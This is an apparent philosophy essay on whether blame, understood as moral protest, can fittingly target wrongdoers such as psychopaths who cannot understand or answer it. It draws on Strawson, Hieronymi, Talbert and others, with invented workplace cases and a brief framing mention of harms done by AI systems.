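# Blame as Moral Protest When the Wrongdoer Cannot Reply, and Protest Against Harms Done by AI Systems

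## Blame and the argument that it needs a reply

Blame is a critical response to someone for a wrong. People may feel it silently or express it aloud, but it involves more than judging that the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the example of a criminal's accomplice who recognises that the crime is wrong but admires his partner's skill instead of blaming him. Philosophers disagree about what blame is and whom it is proper to blame. The hard cases include people who could never understand the blame or answer it. Some philosophers hold that blame is a way of addressing the wrongdoer, so it is out of place where no reply is possible. Others hold that blame is a protest, which registers and rejects what a wrong implies about how others may treat its victim. Such a protest might be appropriate even if the wrongdoer never understands it. The disagreement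 also matters for harms caused by AI systems, since people may want to protest against them even if no machine can understand or answer the protest.

Ruth tells her colleague Martin, in confidence, that she is ill. Both are hoping for the same promotion, and Martin passes the news on to their manager. When Ruth confronts him, he does not deny it or claim that it slipped out. He can tell that she is upset, but he cannot see that he did anything wrong. In his view, he had useful information and he used it. Ruth blames him anyway. She might be making the same mistake as someone who resents the weather, because Martin is not the kind of being that can be a target of blame. Or she might be right to blame him, even though telling him so is useless.

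### Reactive attitudes and quality of will

Discussions of blame usually start from *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, which Coates and Tognazzini, in *The Contours of Blame*, call the founding document of contemporary work on the subject. Strawson wanted to reconcile two sides of the debate about free will. The "optimists" held that blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true (roughly, even if earlier causes fixed everything people do), because these practices regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. The "pessimists" answered that good effects are the wrong sort of basis for blame, and that nobody deserves blame without a deeper kind of freedom. Strawson thought both sides could be reconciled by considering what they had neglected, the feelings of people who deal with one another directly and what those feelings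 respond to.

Strawson's central observation is that people care a great deal about others' attitudes towards them. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it in contempt, but you will normally feel a resentment at the contempt that you won't feel at the accident. The difference lies in the quality of his will, meaning the regard, indifference or ill will that his conduct shows.

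Strawson called responses to the quality of a person's will "reactive attitudes". People feel resentment and gratitude on their own account, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about their own conduct. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Hieronymi describes a reactive attitude as one person's reaction to what she perceives or believes about the quality of another's will, either towards her or towards a third person. Hieronymi counts feeling betrayed as a reactive attitude, but not frustration or disappointment. Strawson also held that reactive attitudes rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill from the people we deal with, and that we resent conduct that appears to flout it.

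Strawson sorted the pleas that can quiet resentment into two groups. Some are excuses, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative". Someone who accepts an excuse still regards the agent as a responsible person, and concludes only that this injury did not show ill will. Other pleas exempt the agent himself, for example because he is only a child or is deranged. We then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see the other person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. This attitude allows fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, and someone who takes it can only pretend to quarrel. Strawson placed people "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense" in the second group. He thought that to the extent that we see someone in this light, we do not see him as subject to moral demands or as a member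 of the moral community.

Martin does not fit neatly under either heading. He knew what he was doing, even though "he hadn't realised" sounds like an excuse. He failed to see that Ruth's confidence gave him a reason to keep quiet, and that looks more like a lack of regard for her than evidence of regard. So if anything lets him off, it has to be an exemption, and whether he qualifies depends on what "cannot see" means. If he could come to see the reason, with patience and frank advice from a friend, he is an ordinary wrongdoer who is obtuse. Philosophers disagree about the case where he has no capacity to see it, now or later. Strawson described how people tend to respond to someone like that, and he plainly thought the response civilised, but he said much less about why lacking a moral sense should exempt anyone from resentment.

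### Blame as a move in a conversation

Several later philosophers treat blame as a form of communication. Gary Watson introduced the idea in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), and he and Stephen Darwall both take reactive attitudes to be moral demands. David Shoemaker agrees, and holds that they are also invitations to the wrongdoer to feel what the blamer feels. Michael McKenna compares blame to a conversation. Brink and Nelkin recount his example in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*. Leslie tells a prejudiced joke (the moral contribution), Daphne responds by blaming her (the moral address), and Leslie acknowledges the offence, apologises and asks for forgiveness (the moral account). Daphne need not say anything angry. She can express her blame by not inviting Leslie to lunch, if both of them would understand it that way.

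These writers differ over what counts as a reply. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, reports a consensus among defenders of the argument below that the blamer wants a sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt expressed through apology and amends. Darwall would include compensation. McKenna's conversational account also allows other replies, such as a justification. Macnamara and Miranda Fricker have their own communicative accounts, in which drawing out guilt or remorse is part of the function or point of blame. The blamer seeks what is generally called uptake, which means that the target understands the blame as blame and answers it.

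### The communication argument

From this picture it seems a short way to the conclusion that Ruth should not blame Martin, if he really has no capacity to see what was wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. To blame someone is to address a demand to that person. *(A protest theorist can deny this.)*
2. A demand makes sense only if the person to whom one addresses it can understand it. *(A protest theorist can deny this as well.)*
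3. Some wrongdoers lack moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral considerations and respond to them, and so cannot understand a moral demand.
4. Therefore, those wrongdoers are not proper targets of blame.

"Understand" has to mean more here than following the words. Martin knows what the sentence "you betrayed me" means. Macnamara, who defends the argument, requires that the target be able to feel guilt, because guilt is a way of appreciating emotionally the force of what one has done. She bases premise 2 on what roles require. A groom makes a promise, so only someone who can promise is eligible to be a groom. In the same way, an addressee's role is to respond, so only someone who can respond is eligible to be an addressee. The response must also come from the addressee. If Macnamara tells her children to clean their rooms, and their grandmother overhears and does it for them, the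 demand has failed even though the rooms are clean.

The argument concerns what a wrongdoer is capable of, not what he does. Someone who could feel guilt but stubbornly refuses to is still a proper target of blame, so the argument does not exempt the obtuse Martin. Philosophers usually have psychopaths in mind, whom they generally take to be competent with other kinds of reasons but not with moral ones. Whether actual psychopaths fit that description is partly an empirical question, and a protest theorist does not need to dispute that they do. The interesting disagreements are over the first two premises.

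Unvoiced blame is a problem for premise 1, because resentment is an emotion that people often keep to themselves. T. M. Scanlon, whom Macnamara quotes, concludes that blame itself is not a form of communication. He says that expressing blame may be pointless if the other person cannot appreciate its force, but that this does not make the blame inappropriate. Watson's answer was that resentment is "incipiently communicative", but even sympathetic readers have found it hard to say what that means. Macnamara replies that a message is already a message before anyone sends it. Brink and Nelkin are unpersuaded by accounts that treat spoken blame as central and silent blame as derivative. They note that people blame the dead, blame from afar and blame in silence, and they find these cases as central as any. They also think it plausible that a child, or a newcomer to a social group, could blame someone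 without yet knowing the norms for how blamers and blamed deal with each other.

A protest theorist can accept that blame is often a demand on the wrongdoer but deny that it always is, as Talbert (2012) does in *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*. If he is right, the rest of the argument does not apply to blame that makes no such demand.

Premise 2 seems more plausible than premise 1, the claim that blame is always such a demand. It would be odd to demand in earnest that a man fly. But "makes sense" can mean either that a demand has a point or that it is intelligible. Demanding the impossible is pointless, and someone who expects it to work is confused about what the other person can do, but she is not necessarily wrong about what he did. A protest theorist might therefore allow that Ruth makes a demand of Martin, and hold that in making it she states what he owed her, which she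 can do intelligibly whether or not he can follow. A defender of the argument will answer that this is no longer a demand in the relevant sense, because to demand something is to try to get a response from someone. That answer seems fair, but it makes the argument depend on premise 1, and it is far from obvious that everyone who blames is trying to get a response.

Even if the communication argument fails, Martin may still not be open to blame. Macnamara distinguishes that argument from one about quality of will, which does not depend on blame being addressed to anyone. Resenting someone involves representing him as having done wrong with a certain quality of will. If a person without moral competence cannot show the relevant kind of ill will or disregard, Ruth's resentment misrepresents Martin even if she wants no reply from him. The protest theorist therefore also has to explain how such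 a person's conduct can be more than a misfortune for the victim. Talbert, in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, argues that a morally ignorant act can still express an objectionable judgment about how much the victim's interests matter.

### Three distinctions

A response is fitting if it is correct given what its object is like, whether or not it does any good. Fear of a dangerous snake is fitting even if panic makes a bite more likely. Similarly, to be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame for something one did. Brink and Nelkin note that blaming a blameworthy person can be counterproductive. Blame can also be useful when it is not fitting. A manager who blames an innocent employee to keep the rest of the staff careful may get the result she wanted. The pessimists in Strawson's lecture made this point when they complained that the good effects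 of blame are not the right kind of reason for it.

The word "appropriate", common in this literature, can obscure the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly uses it for fitting, permissible and effective blame alike. According to Macnamara, defenders of the communication argument hold that blaming someone who lacks moral competence is senseless or unintelligible, which is a stronger claim than that it is ineffective. To establish this, they need more than the observation that Ruth's blame will be ineffective with Martin.

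Blame can be felt without being expressed. Ruth may resent Martin for years and never mention it. Coates and Tognazzini give the example of discovering, to your horror, that your spouse still blames you for something you did long ago. They point out that private praise sounds strange in a way that private blame does not. Felt and expressed blame are also judged by different standards, since a rebuke can be cruel, badly timed or dangerous to the person who makes it even when the resentment behind it is fitting.

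Unvoiced blame is hard for protest theorists to explain too. Workers do not seem to protest against their conditions just by having attitudes about them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, so it is unclear how silent resentment could be a protest. Brink and Nelkin allow that people can protest silently, but they think people do this by doing inwardly some of what they would do in public, such as going over the wrong and voicing demands in their heads. If so, silent protest is modelled on communicative protest, which is a difficulty for critics of the communication argument.

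**Moral standing and standing to blame.** Victims have moral standing, meaning that their interests and claims count. Martin treated Ruth's illness as material for his own use, and by protesting she insists that she has this standing. Philosophers use "standing to blame" for something else, which is whether a particular person is in a position to blame the wrongdoer. The usual reason to doubt it is hypocrisy, but the blamer may also be meddling in other people's business or complicit in the wrong. Suppose Ruth passed on a friend's secret last year to get ahead. Martin could then ask who she is to complain, and he might have a point, but she would still have the same claim to better treatment from him.

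## The threat that a wrong poses to its victim's standing

Ruth's manager already knows that she is ill, and nothing Ruth says to Martin will change that. The leak is over, so if her blame is a protest, she must be protesting against something else. Protest theorists usually answer that she rejects the leak's implication that a colleague is free to use her illness to get ahead. Hieronymi (2001) developed this answer in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* to solve a puzzle about forgiveness.

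### Resentment as protest

Forgiving someone involves giving up resentment, but not every way of losing resentment is forgiveness. Someone who took a pill to get rid of it would feel better without having forgiven anybody. Hieronymi concludes that a person who forgives must change her mind about something. It is hard to see what, because she also has to hold on to three judgments:

1. The act was wrong, and serious enough to deserve attention.
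2. The wrongdoer is a member of the moral community, and people can expect better of him.
3. The victim has a claim not to suffer such treatment.

If Ruth gives up any of these, she lets Martin off rather than forgiving him. She might tell herself that offices are like that, and stop taking the act seriously. She might decide that nobody can expect any better of Martin, and so think less of him. Or she might remember passing on a friend's secret last year, and wonder what right she has to be angry. Hieronymi thinks that people who reason in this last way believe their own past wrongs forfeit their claim to decent treatment, and so in a sense condone what happened to them.

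But these judgments also seem to justify resentment in the first place. Hieronymi compares resentment to belief, since people have it for reasons and, if they are functioning well, lose it when they no longer have those reasons. Excuses work by removing the reasons. If Ruth learned that Martin had misheard her and thought her illness was common knowledge, she would no longer think that he had betrayed her, and her resentment should fade. An apology cannot work this way, because anyone who sincerely apologises admits the wrong.

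Hieronymi's solution is that resentment rests on a further judgment, which the other three support unless something intervenes. This is the judgment that the past wrong makes a threatening claim. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An action reveals how the person who did it values the people it affects.
2. A wrong therefore carries an implied claim, that people may treat the victim in this way.
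3. As long as nothing marks the act as a wrong, the implied claim stands and threatens the victim.
4. To resent the act is to challenge that claim.

Apology, restitution, punishment and condemnation can all mark an act as a wrong. Hieronymi writes that if none of these has happened, "there is at least your resentment".

The first step explains why people don't resent accidents, which express nothing about the victim. It also makes the account hard to apply to a wrongdoer without moral competence. Hieronymi holds that an event could carry no claim about the victim if the person behind it were incapable of making "moral statements with his actions". She adds that we rarely resent children or the "psychologically infirm", because their claims don't carry enough weight. Talbert borrows her idea to defend blaming people who cannot understand the blame, and therefore has to show that their acts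 still carry an implied claim. Anyone who protests against a machine's conduct faces a harder version of this problem.

Hieronymi thinks the protest is directed at the implied claim, not at the person who made it. She thinks this is more accurate, since people who explain why they resent someone usually describe how he belittled or disrespected them. Her account also separates resentment from the wish to hurt. Bishop Joseph Butler called resentment a weapon against injury and injustice in one sermon, and in the next described it as a passion that aims at misery. On Hieronymi's account, Ruth can resent what Martin did without wanting him to suffer, and may only want him to apologise.

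### How apology, punishment and condemnation remove the threat

When Martin apologises, he takes back the claim his act implied. Because he no longer makes that claim, Ruth's resentment has lost its point, and Hieronymi thinks that continuing to resent him would be vindictive. He cannot change what he meant at the time, but later events can change what an act signifies. Hieronymi compares this to marriage vows. If your spouse leaves you, you will probably come to see the vows very differently, without concluding that your spouse was insincere when making them.

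He also doesn't have to convince Ruth that he will be discreet in future. She could accept his apology and never confide in him again. He could then complain that she didn't trust him, but not that she hadn't forgiven him, so the threat is not the risk that he will do it again.

Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, gives a different account of forgiveness, on which resentment may remain fitting even after the wrongdoer has responded well to it, but the victim then has strong practical reasons to set it aside. The disagreement matters for what protest is. On Hieronymi's view, someone who still resents after an adequate apology has misjudged the present situation, whereas on Wallace's she may be responding correctly to what happened, though she would do better to stop. Wallace's view seems easier to accept for terrible wrongs, where it would be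 strange to tell the victim that an apology had made her anger a mistake. But Hieronymi better explains why victims want an apology in particular, and why the wrongdoer's suffering or other acts of kindness would not do.

Jean Hampton and Jeffrie Murphy had discussed the meaning of wrongs in their book *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988). Murphy called moral injuries messages, by which a wrongdoer tells his victim things like "I count but you do not". Hampton, as Hieronymi reports, discussed at length how punishment can change the moral significance of a wrong. Unlike apology, punishment does not need the wrongdoer's agreement, so an employer can discipline Martin whether or not he ever sees why. Hieronymi accepts that punishing someone is one way of marking an act as wrong, but she stays neutral on whether retribution is just, and denies that protesting against a wrong commits anyone to wanting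 retribution.

Other people can also do much to counter this threat without punishing anyone. Hieronymi suggests that a victim with strong support from her community might be able to forgive a wrongdoer who never repents. She would have to believe that others will acknowledge the wrong even if she stops resenting it, that they will keep expecting better of the wrongdoer, and that she commands respect despite what happened. But if the people around her still see her as diminished, a sincere apology may not be enough, and she might reasonably want a public acknowledgment before she forgives. Hieronymi's reason is that the meaning of a wrong persists "in social space", so the wrongdoer cannot cancel it by himself.

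### Worth, recognised standing and confidence

Hieronymi says she is deliberately vague about whether a wrong threatens the victim's worth, the relationship or something else. More precision helps, because a wrong might damage a person's worth, her recognised standing or her own confidence in her worth, and it cannot damage all three in the same way.

*An American Dilemma* reprints a story that the Black American educator Booker T. Washington used to tell about the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. Douglass was travelling in Pennsylvania and had to ride in the baggage car because of his colour, although he had paid the same fare as everyone else. A white passenger came to say he was sorry that Douglass had been degraded. Douglass replied, "They cannot degrade Frederick Douglass."

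If people have worth simply because they are people, Douglass was right. No railway could lower his worth or his moral standing, which he had whether or not anyone acknowledged it. But his recognised standing, meaning how far other people actually treated him as someone who counts, was low while he sat in the baggage car, and each passenger who found the arrangement normal helped to keep it low. Confidence is separate from both kinds of standing. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) describes an attack on self-respect as an action, policy or practice that threatens to make someone feel morally inferior. Douglass evidently kept his confidence, but another passenger in his place might have begun to wonder whether they were inferior.

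When protest theorists speak of a threat, they should mean a threat to the victim's recognised standing or to the victim's confidence in their own worth. The claim that a wrong implies about its victim's worth is false, but the wrong can lead others to act as if the claim were true, or lead the victim to half believe it.

Even this may rely too heavily on the word "threat". Victims sometimes fight back against an aggressor they have no hope of stopping. A popular justification is that they are defending their honour, dignity or moral standing, but Flanigan (2023) argues that it fails. Protest theorists don't need this justification. Someone who contradicts a lie may simply think that it is false, that it is about her, and that she should not let it pass. She does not suppose that the lie will become true if she says nothing.

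### Protest with no hope of moving the oppressor

*Self-Respect and Protest* (Boxill 1976) starts from Washington's turn-of-the-twentieth-century dispute about protest with W. E. B. Du Bois, the sociologist and campaigner for Black civil rights. Washington granted that protest sometimes improved conditions, but he objected to people who kept protesting against wrongs that they could do nothing decisive to end. He thought it was servile of them to rely on others' sympathy when they should have relied on their own efforts. If they could not act, he thought, they should stay silent and wait for an opportunity.

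Du Bois thought this got self-respect backwards. In an essay that History Matters reproduces, he described Washington's programme as including "submission and silence as to civil and political rights". Boxill recounts that Du Bois denied that protest is an appeal for sympathy, and held that people who never openly express their outrage at injustice will lose their self-respect in the long run, however hard they fight injustice in other ways. Boxill agrees. He argues that ending injustice is one reason to protest, but that by protesting people also display their self-respect and come to know that they have it.

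Someone who puts up with ill-treatment for years because complaining would be dangerous behaves, from the outside, just like someone who thinks she deserves it. She may be sure at first that she is only being prudent, but prudence can become a habit, and after a while she may not be able to tell whether she still objects. If she then speaks up, she has some evidence that she does. The evidence may be even better when the protest is hopeless, because she cannot have spoken up in order to gain something.

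Boxill's argument favours protest that somebody can hear. Dixon, in *Self-Respect & The Obligation to Resist Oppression*, maintains that purely inner resistance gives a person no evidence that she values herself properly, and concludes that physical resistance is the least she must do. That conclusion goes too far, since a public speech would seem to be enough evidence. But the worry about inner resistance is fair, so Boxill's argument gives Ruth little support if she resents Martin and never mentions it.

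This reason for protesting also doesn't establish that the protest is fitting. Reassurance about one's own self-respect is a benefit of protesting, as a change in the law would be, and a man who angrily protested against an imaginary insult might come away just as reassured. Boxill is concerned with people who really have been wronged, and their protest is fitting because of that wrong.

### Asserting a claim on one's own behalf

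Wallace uses "claim" in another sense, to mean something a person is entitled to from someone else. He thinks morality between people consists of obligations that one person owes to another. Martin owed his silence to Ruth, so he did more than break a rule about confidences. On this view, resentment is a way of asserting such a claim on one's own behalf. Wallace connects resentment with people's sense that they have a kind of moral standing or dignity.

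This adds something to Hieronymi's account. If everyone in the office condemned Martin, nobody would be left who thought it acceptable for colleagues to treat Ruth that way, and the claim implied by his act would pose very little threat. But if Ruth herself shrugged it off as a breach of the staff handbook, she would overlook the fact that he broke *her* confidence. Her friends can be indignant for her, but they can't assert her claim against Martin as their own.

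Wallace is less helpful to Ruth in another respect. His model of healthy blame is a conversation in which the victim voices a grievance and the wrongdoer acknowledges it, apologises and makes amends. He calls blame pathological when its features prevent it from becoming part of such an exchange. If Martin could never reply, Ruth's resentment could not lead to this exchange, but that need not make it pathological, because the faults in Wallace's examples lie with the blamer. One example is a boss who screams at his subordinates and throws plates to make them defer to him, when they have done nothing they could apologise for. Ruth has a real grievance, and Martin is the obstacle to repair.

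Wallace's main example of blame gone wrong is what he calls the politics of grievance, in which people are primed for anger and seek out rallies, broadcasts and social media posts that provoke it. He compares it to Nietzsche's *ressentiment*, the hostility, close to envy, that powerless people feel towards those who have what they lack. He asks what need the anger satisfies, since people appear to enjoy it. For a protest theorist, feeling diminished is not enough, because without a wrong there is no implied claim to reject, however sincerely someone feels that others look down on her. Wallace also describes the opposite failure, in which people have ready-made ways of dismissing the anger of oppressed or marginalised groups. Those groups may have every reason to protest and still find that nobody takes up their complaint.

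### Can a finished act threaten anyone?

Martin's conversation with the manager lasted only a few minutes, but what it implied about Ruth stands until someone repudiates it, just as an error in a public register stands until someone corrects it. Hieronymi considers the objection that a past event has already done its harm and cannot go on threatening the victim. She replies that the event's meaning persists.

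The reply is convincing when other people know about the wrong and might take their cue from it. It is weaker when only the victim and the wrongdoer ever knew about it, especially if the wrongdoer has since died. It is then hard to say where the claim persists, except in the victim's mind. A protest theorist could say that the victim's confidence is still at risk. If it isn't, the theorist can instead compare protest to contradicting a lie, which people sensibly do long after the liar has gone.

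### Does a secure person have anything to protest against?

Vasanthakumar (2023), in *Other-Regarding Aspects of the Duty of Self-Respect*, retells an incident from a magazine report about a fair. A woman gets off a ride in high spirits, chats to the men who run it, and laughs off a comment full of sexual innuendo. The reporter asks if she noticed something like sexual harassment. Whether or not she noticed, she answers, "why does it have to be my deal?" She adds that there are unpleasant people in the world, and she doesn't see why that should keep her off the ride.

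She sounds as if the comment did not threaten her at all. We might admire her for that, and think that people who do feel threatened lack confidence. Hieronymi thinks that Hampton held something like this view. On Hieronymi's reading, Hampton believes that a victim forgives by no longer letting the offence threaten her, so that she stops taking it as evidence that the wrongdoer is rotten.

Hieronymi answers that people ought to care what others think of them, because to disregard someone's evaluation is to disregard him. That is why it is so belittling to say that someone "isn't worth the trouble." If Ruth respects Martin as an equal, his low view of her matters to her, and she will protest against it because it is wrong about something important. This answer has some merit, but it applies only to wrongdoers whom the victim regards as moral peers, a limit Hieronymi accepts. So it helps least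 when the wrongdoer lacks moral competence, which is the case that critics of the communication argument most need.

Another reply does not depend on who the wrongdoer is. Stephen Darwall calls valuing oneself as the moral equal of everyone else "recognition self-respect". According to *What's a Woman Worth?*, it includes being unwilling to tolerate violations of one's rights. A person could have this in full, without any self-doubt. She would have nothing to fear from the implied claim, but she would still reject it. Douglass was sure of his worth, and his answer to the passenger still reads very much like a protest.

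None of this shows that the woman at the fair did anything wrong. A protest would have been fitting, but that doesn't mean she had to make one. She wanted to enjoy the ride, and she may have judged that the men had taken up enough of her afternoon.

### An insult before witnesses

Anna, a junior architect, is presenting costs to eight colleagues when Paul, a senior partner, interrupts to ask, "Can we hear from somebody who can count?" A few people laugh. Anna's figures are correct, but the meeting moves on and nobody mentions the remark again. The remark implies that Paul is allowed to humiliate Anna in front of her colleagues whenever he likes, and so far nothing has happened to contradict that.

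Paul is the obvious person to remove the threat. If he stops Anna in the corridor that evening and apologises properly, he withdraws the claim, and she may have no reason to go on resenting him. (Saying only that he is sorry she was upset would not withdraw it.) But the eight people who were in the room don't know about that conversation, so as far as they can tell, it is still acceptable to talk to Anna like that. To repair her recognised standing, he would have to apologise in front of them, or at least let them know that he has apologised.

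The witnesses could have done much of this themselves. If one of them had said "that was uncalled for, and her figures are right", Paul might have been unmoved, but his remark would have been much less likely to influence how others treat Anna. Their silence is part of the problem, because she cannot tell whether they were embarrassed or agreed with him. They can still speak up at the next meeting, even if Paul is incapable of seeing what was wrong, because they don't need his cooperation. The firm could reprimand him with a similar effect, although the witnesses would learn nothing from a confidential note in his file.

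Anna can do less about her recognised standing, since it depends on other people. If she resents the remark in silence, then on Hieronymi's view she rejects what it implied, but nobody else will learn that she does. Or she can tell Paul, in front of the same eight people, that he should not have spoken to her like that. Even if he shrugs, the others will know that she did not accept the remark as her due, and she will know it too if she had begun to wonder about that herself.

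## Talbert's account of protest against those who cannot understand it

Anna's protest might get through to Paul even if he shrugs it off at the time. If he were incapable of seeing why humiliating her matters, her protest could not get through, and she might have nothing to protest against. Hieronymi thinks someone who cannot make moral statements through his actions makes no claim about the people he hurts. Matthew Talbert adopts her idea of protest but rejects this limit.

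In *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*, Talbert argues that a person who is blind to moral reasons can still act on judgments about reasons, and can therefore treat a victim's interests as not counting. He also argues that someone's blameworthiness often doesn't depend on whether he could have responded to moral reasons. He adds that a victim can blame someone by protesting, even if she is not chiefly making a demand of him or trying to start a conversation. Talbert uses each argument to answer a different objection, and he has defended all three in other papers, usually by discussing psychopaths.

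### What a psychopath's act implies

In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) replies to Dana Nelkin and adopts her idealised description of psychopaths. The psychopaths she describes are generally rational but constitutionally incapable of seeing other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. They can plan, weigh up options and do well in a job.

Suppose that Martin is like this. He understands that Ruth told him about her illness in confidence, that she will be upset if he passes it on, and that it may cost her the promotion. He may even know that most people would call it a betrayal. He does not see that any of this counts against telling the manager, except so far as it might make trouble for him. Because he has no grasp of moral standing, he can't form the judgment that Ruth's moral standing is no reason to keep quiet. But he can judge that her being hurt is no reason to keep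 quiet, since that takes only a general understanding of reasons. Applied to Martin, Talbert's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Martin acts on judgments about what gives him a reason to do something and what does not.
2. He knew the leak would hurt Ruth and went ahead to improve his own chances, so his act expresses the judgment that her being hurt is no reason to hold back.
3. That judgment denies the importance of something that matters morally, whether or not Martin can think about it in moral terms.
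4. His act therefore treats Ruth as someone whose interests don't count, and she can fittingly resent it.

Nelkin thinks the argument goes wrong at the last step. She says that failing to respect someone is very different from disrespecting her, and that a psychopath only does the former. She illustrates the difference with Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge that something would taste good and that this is a reason to eat it, but can make hardly any other practical judgments. If Psychlops ate you, its behaviour would in a thin sense imply that your death doesn't matter. Watson concludes that such a creature is ferocious but too simple to be malicious.

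Watson thinks that psychopaths, by contrast, can be cruel, because they live among other people as colleagues and relatives, they can oppose what someone else wants just because she wants it, and some of them enjoy causing pain. Talbert agrees, and adds that a psychopath makes judgments about reasons in all areas of his life, much as everyone else does. Nelkin replies that this sophistication makes no difference, because the psychopath is no better able than Psychlops to see another person's interests as giving him a reason.

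Psychlops and Martin differ in another way that seems to favour Talbert. Psychlops has no idea that injuries matter to anyone. Martin presumably treats his own embarrassment as something to avoid, and he knows that Ruth treats hers the same way, since he is a good judge of how she will react. So he understands how a person's interests give her reasons, but he leaves Ruth's interests out when he decides what to do. That looks closer to disrespect than to a mere absence of respect. Nelkin could still reply that Martin only predicts Ruth's behaviour, as a beekeeper predicts what bees will do, without understanding her interests as reasons.

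Nelkin also argues from kindness. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys watching other people have fun, just as he enjoys beer and car chases. He might make many people happy, but she would not call him kind, because he wouldn't do it for their sake. If kindness requires moral understanding, cruelty presumably does too. Talbert grants this symmetry for the sake of argument but disputes Nelkin's judgment that the man isn't kind. He suspects that the beer and car chases make the man seem seedier than necessary. Someone who loved opera and liked treating others to it would seem at least amiable, and something like gratitude towards him would be appropriate. We still thank a stranger for a favour when he tells us truthfully that he enjoyed doing it.

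This reply is less convincing than the main argument. The stranger would presumably have stopped if his help had turned out unwelcome, whereas the psychopath would have stopped only if he was no longer enjoying himself. But the symmetry isn't very well supported either, since Nelkin admits she is not sure what the counterpart of acting for someone's sake would be for cruelty.

The dispute partly depends on what resentment represents. On most accounts, emotions represent their objects, and an emotion is fitting if it represents its object accurately. Ruth's resentment of a psychopathic Martin is mistaken if resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did, but accurate if it includes only the thought that he deliberately and without justification treated her in a way she did not deserve. Talbert finds it plausible that resentment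 includes only the simpler thought. Even if it requires the more complex one, he says, a closely related emotion responds to a rational agent's setting himself against our interests without justification, and having that emotion would feel much like blaming.

The fallback is a bigger concession than it may seem, since Nelkin was asking whether psychopaths are open to blame rather than something similar. But for someone who thinks of blame as protest, the name of the emotion matters less than whether the act implies anything false about the victim, and Talbert gives a reason to think it does.

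### Whether he could have known better

Talbert thinks it matters much less than it appears to whether a wrongdoer could have seen what was wrong, though many people will feel that this makes an ordinary wrongdoer worse than a psychopath. He asks you to imagine two people who each knowingly injure you to get what they want, without considering whether it is justified. One has the general capacity to recognise moral reasons but doesn't use it on this occasion, and the other is a psychopath. They foresaw the same injury and acted from the same motives, so it is hard to see why you should resent only the one with the unused capacity.

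Nelkin answers that a person with moral understanding can be indifferent in a way that a psychopath can't, because she can be aware that something matters and still not care. Talbert points out that this describes someone who actually understands the moral reasons, whereas the competent person in his example had only the capacity to understand them. If blame required actual understanding, it would be fitting only towards people who knew, at the time or earlier, that they were doing wrong. That would excuse many ordinary wrongdoers who never considered the matter. If the capacity alone is enough, we need to know what it adds when the person doesn't use it.

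The capacity might matter to whether blame is fair, since we can expect better of someone who has it, and perhaps it is unfair to blame people who could not have done better. Talbert connects his reply to a 1969 paper in which Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's cases, someone stands ready to force a man to act in a certain way but never has to intervene, because the man does it for his own reasons. The man's lack of an alternative played no part in what he did.

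The parallel is imperfect because in Frankfurt's cases the thing that removes the alternative plays no part in the act, while a psychopath's blindness to moral reasons helps to explain why he hurts people. Talbert answers that it matters how an inability explains an act. If a compulsion makes someone act, the act doesn't show what he thinks about the victim, so he has an excuse. A person who can't see any reason to spare you may act with complete self-control, and would have held back if he had thought he had a decisive reason to. He is unable to act rightly mainly in the sense that the wrong act is bound to seem worth doing to him. That doesn't make his conduct any less deliberate or dismissive of you.

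This seems right, but it addresses only one kind of unfairness. Someone may agree that a psychopath's act shows what he thinks, and still feel that he was unlucky to be someone who thinks it. Talbert holds that this bad luck does not change what the act expresses. The luck might still make some forms of blame too harsh, depending on what blame does to the person blamed.

### Protest that seeks no reply

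Even if a psychopath's act implies something objectionable about his victim, the communication argument implies that telling him so is pointless. According to Macnamara, Talbert accepts that blame is sometimes a "Watsonian demand", made in the hope of contrition or reform, but says that at other times it is "Du Boisian protest". Following Boxill's account of protest and self-respect, he says that someone may protest simply to affirm and strengthen her commitment to her own moral standing. Her protest may be for herself alone, and it makes sense even if the wrongdoer pays no attention, because she isn't trying to change his mind.

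Talbert supports this with cases in which nobody doubts that blame is appropriate. In a 2008 passage that Macnamara quotes, he discusses the prisoners of a Nazi concentration camp, who surely condemned the people murdering them. Their condemnation insisted on their standing as human beings, and it still had a point even when it failed to move a hardened executioner. Talbert finds it strange to suppose that the prisoners' blame was appropriate only because of the remote possibility that an executioner would have a change of heart at the last moment.

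Talbert makes the point more generally in the 2012 paper. If the purpose of blame were to make the wrongdoer contrite, then whenever blame failed to do so, we would have to conclude that we should not have blamed him. And if we firmly believed beforehand that a morally competent wrongdoer would not respond, it would be wrong to blame him. Both conclusions are hard to accept. People who blame a stubborn relative for the tenth time are often sure that it will do no good, and they don't seem confused about what blame is.

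Watson replies that the executioner and the psychopath are unreachable in different ways. Now and then a Nazi or a Mafioso comes back to the moral point of view. Watson says "come back" because such people have moral sensibilities that they have suppressed or extend only to their own side, whereas the psychopath has nothing to come back to. Macnamara adds that blaming someone without the capacity to respond is like making a promise to a donkey. On her view, a psychopath isn't the sort of person one can blame, just as a donkey isn't the sort of thing to which one can make a promise.

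Macnamara is right that the camp example doesn't settle the matter by itself. The executioners were morally competent, so a defender of the communication argument can agree that it was fitting to blame them. The example does show that people can have a good reason to condemn a wrongdoer even when they don't expect to reach him. To extend this point to the psychopath, Talbert also needs his argument that the psychopath's act expresses a judgment about the victim. If that argument works, the comparison with the donkey looks less apt, because a promise needs someone to receive it, while the prisoners could reject what the camp implied about them even if no one received their protest.

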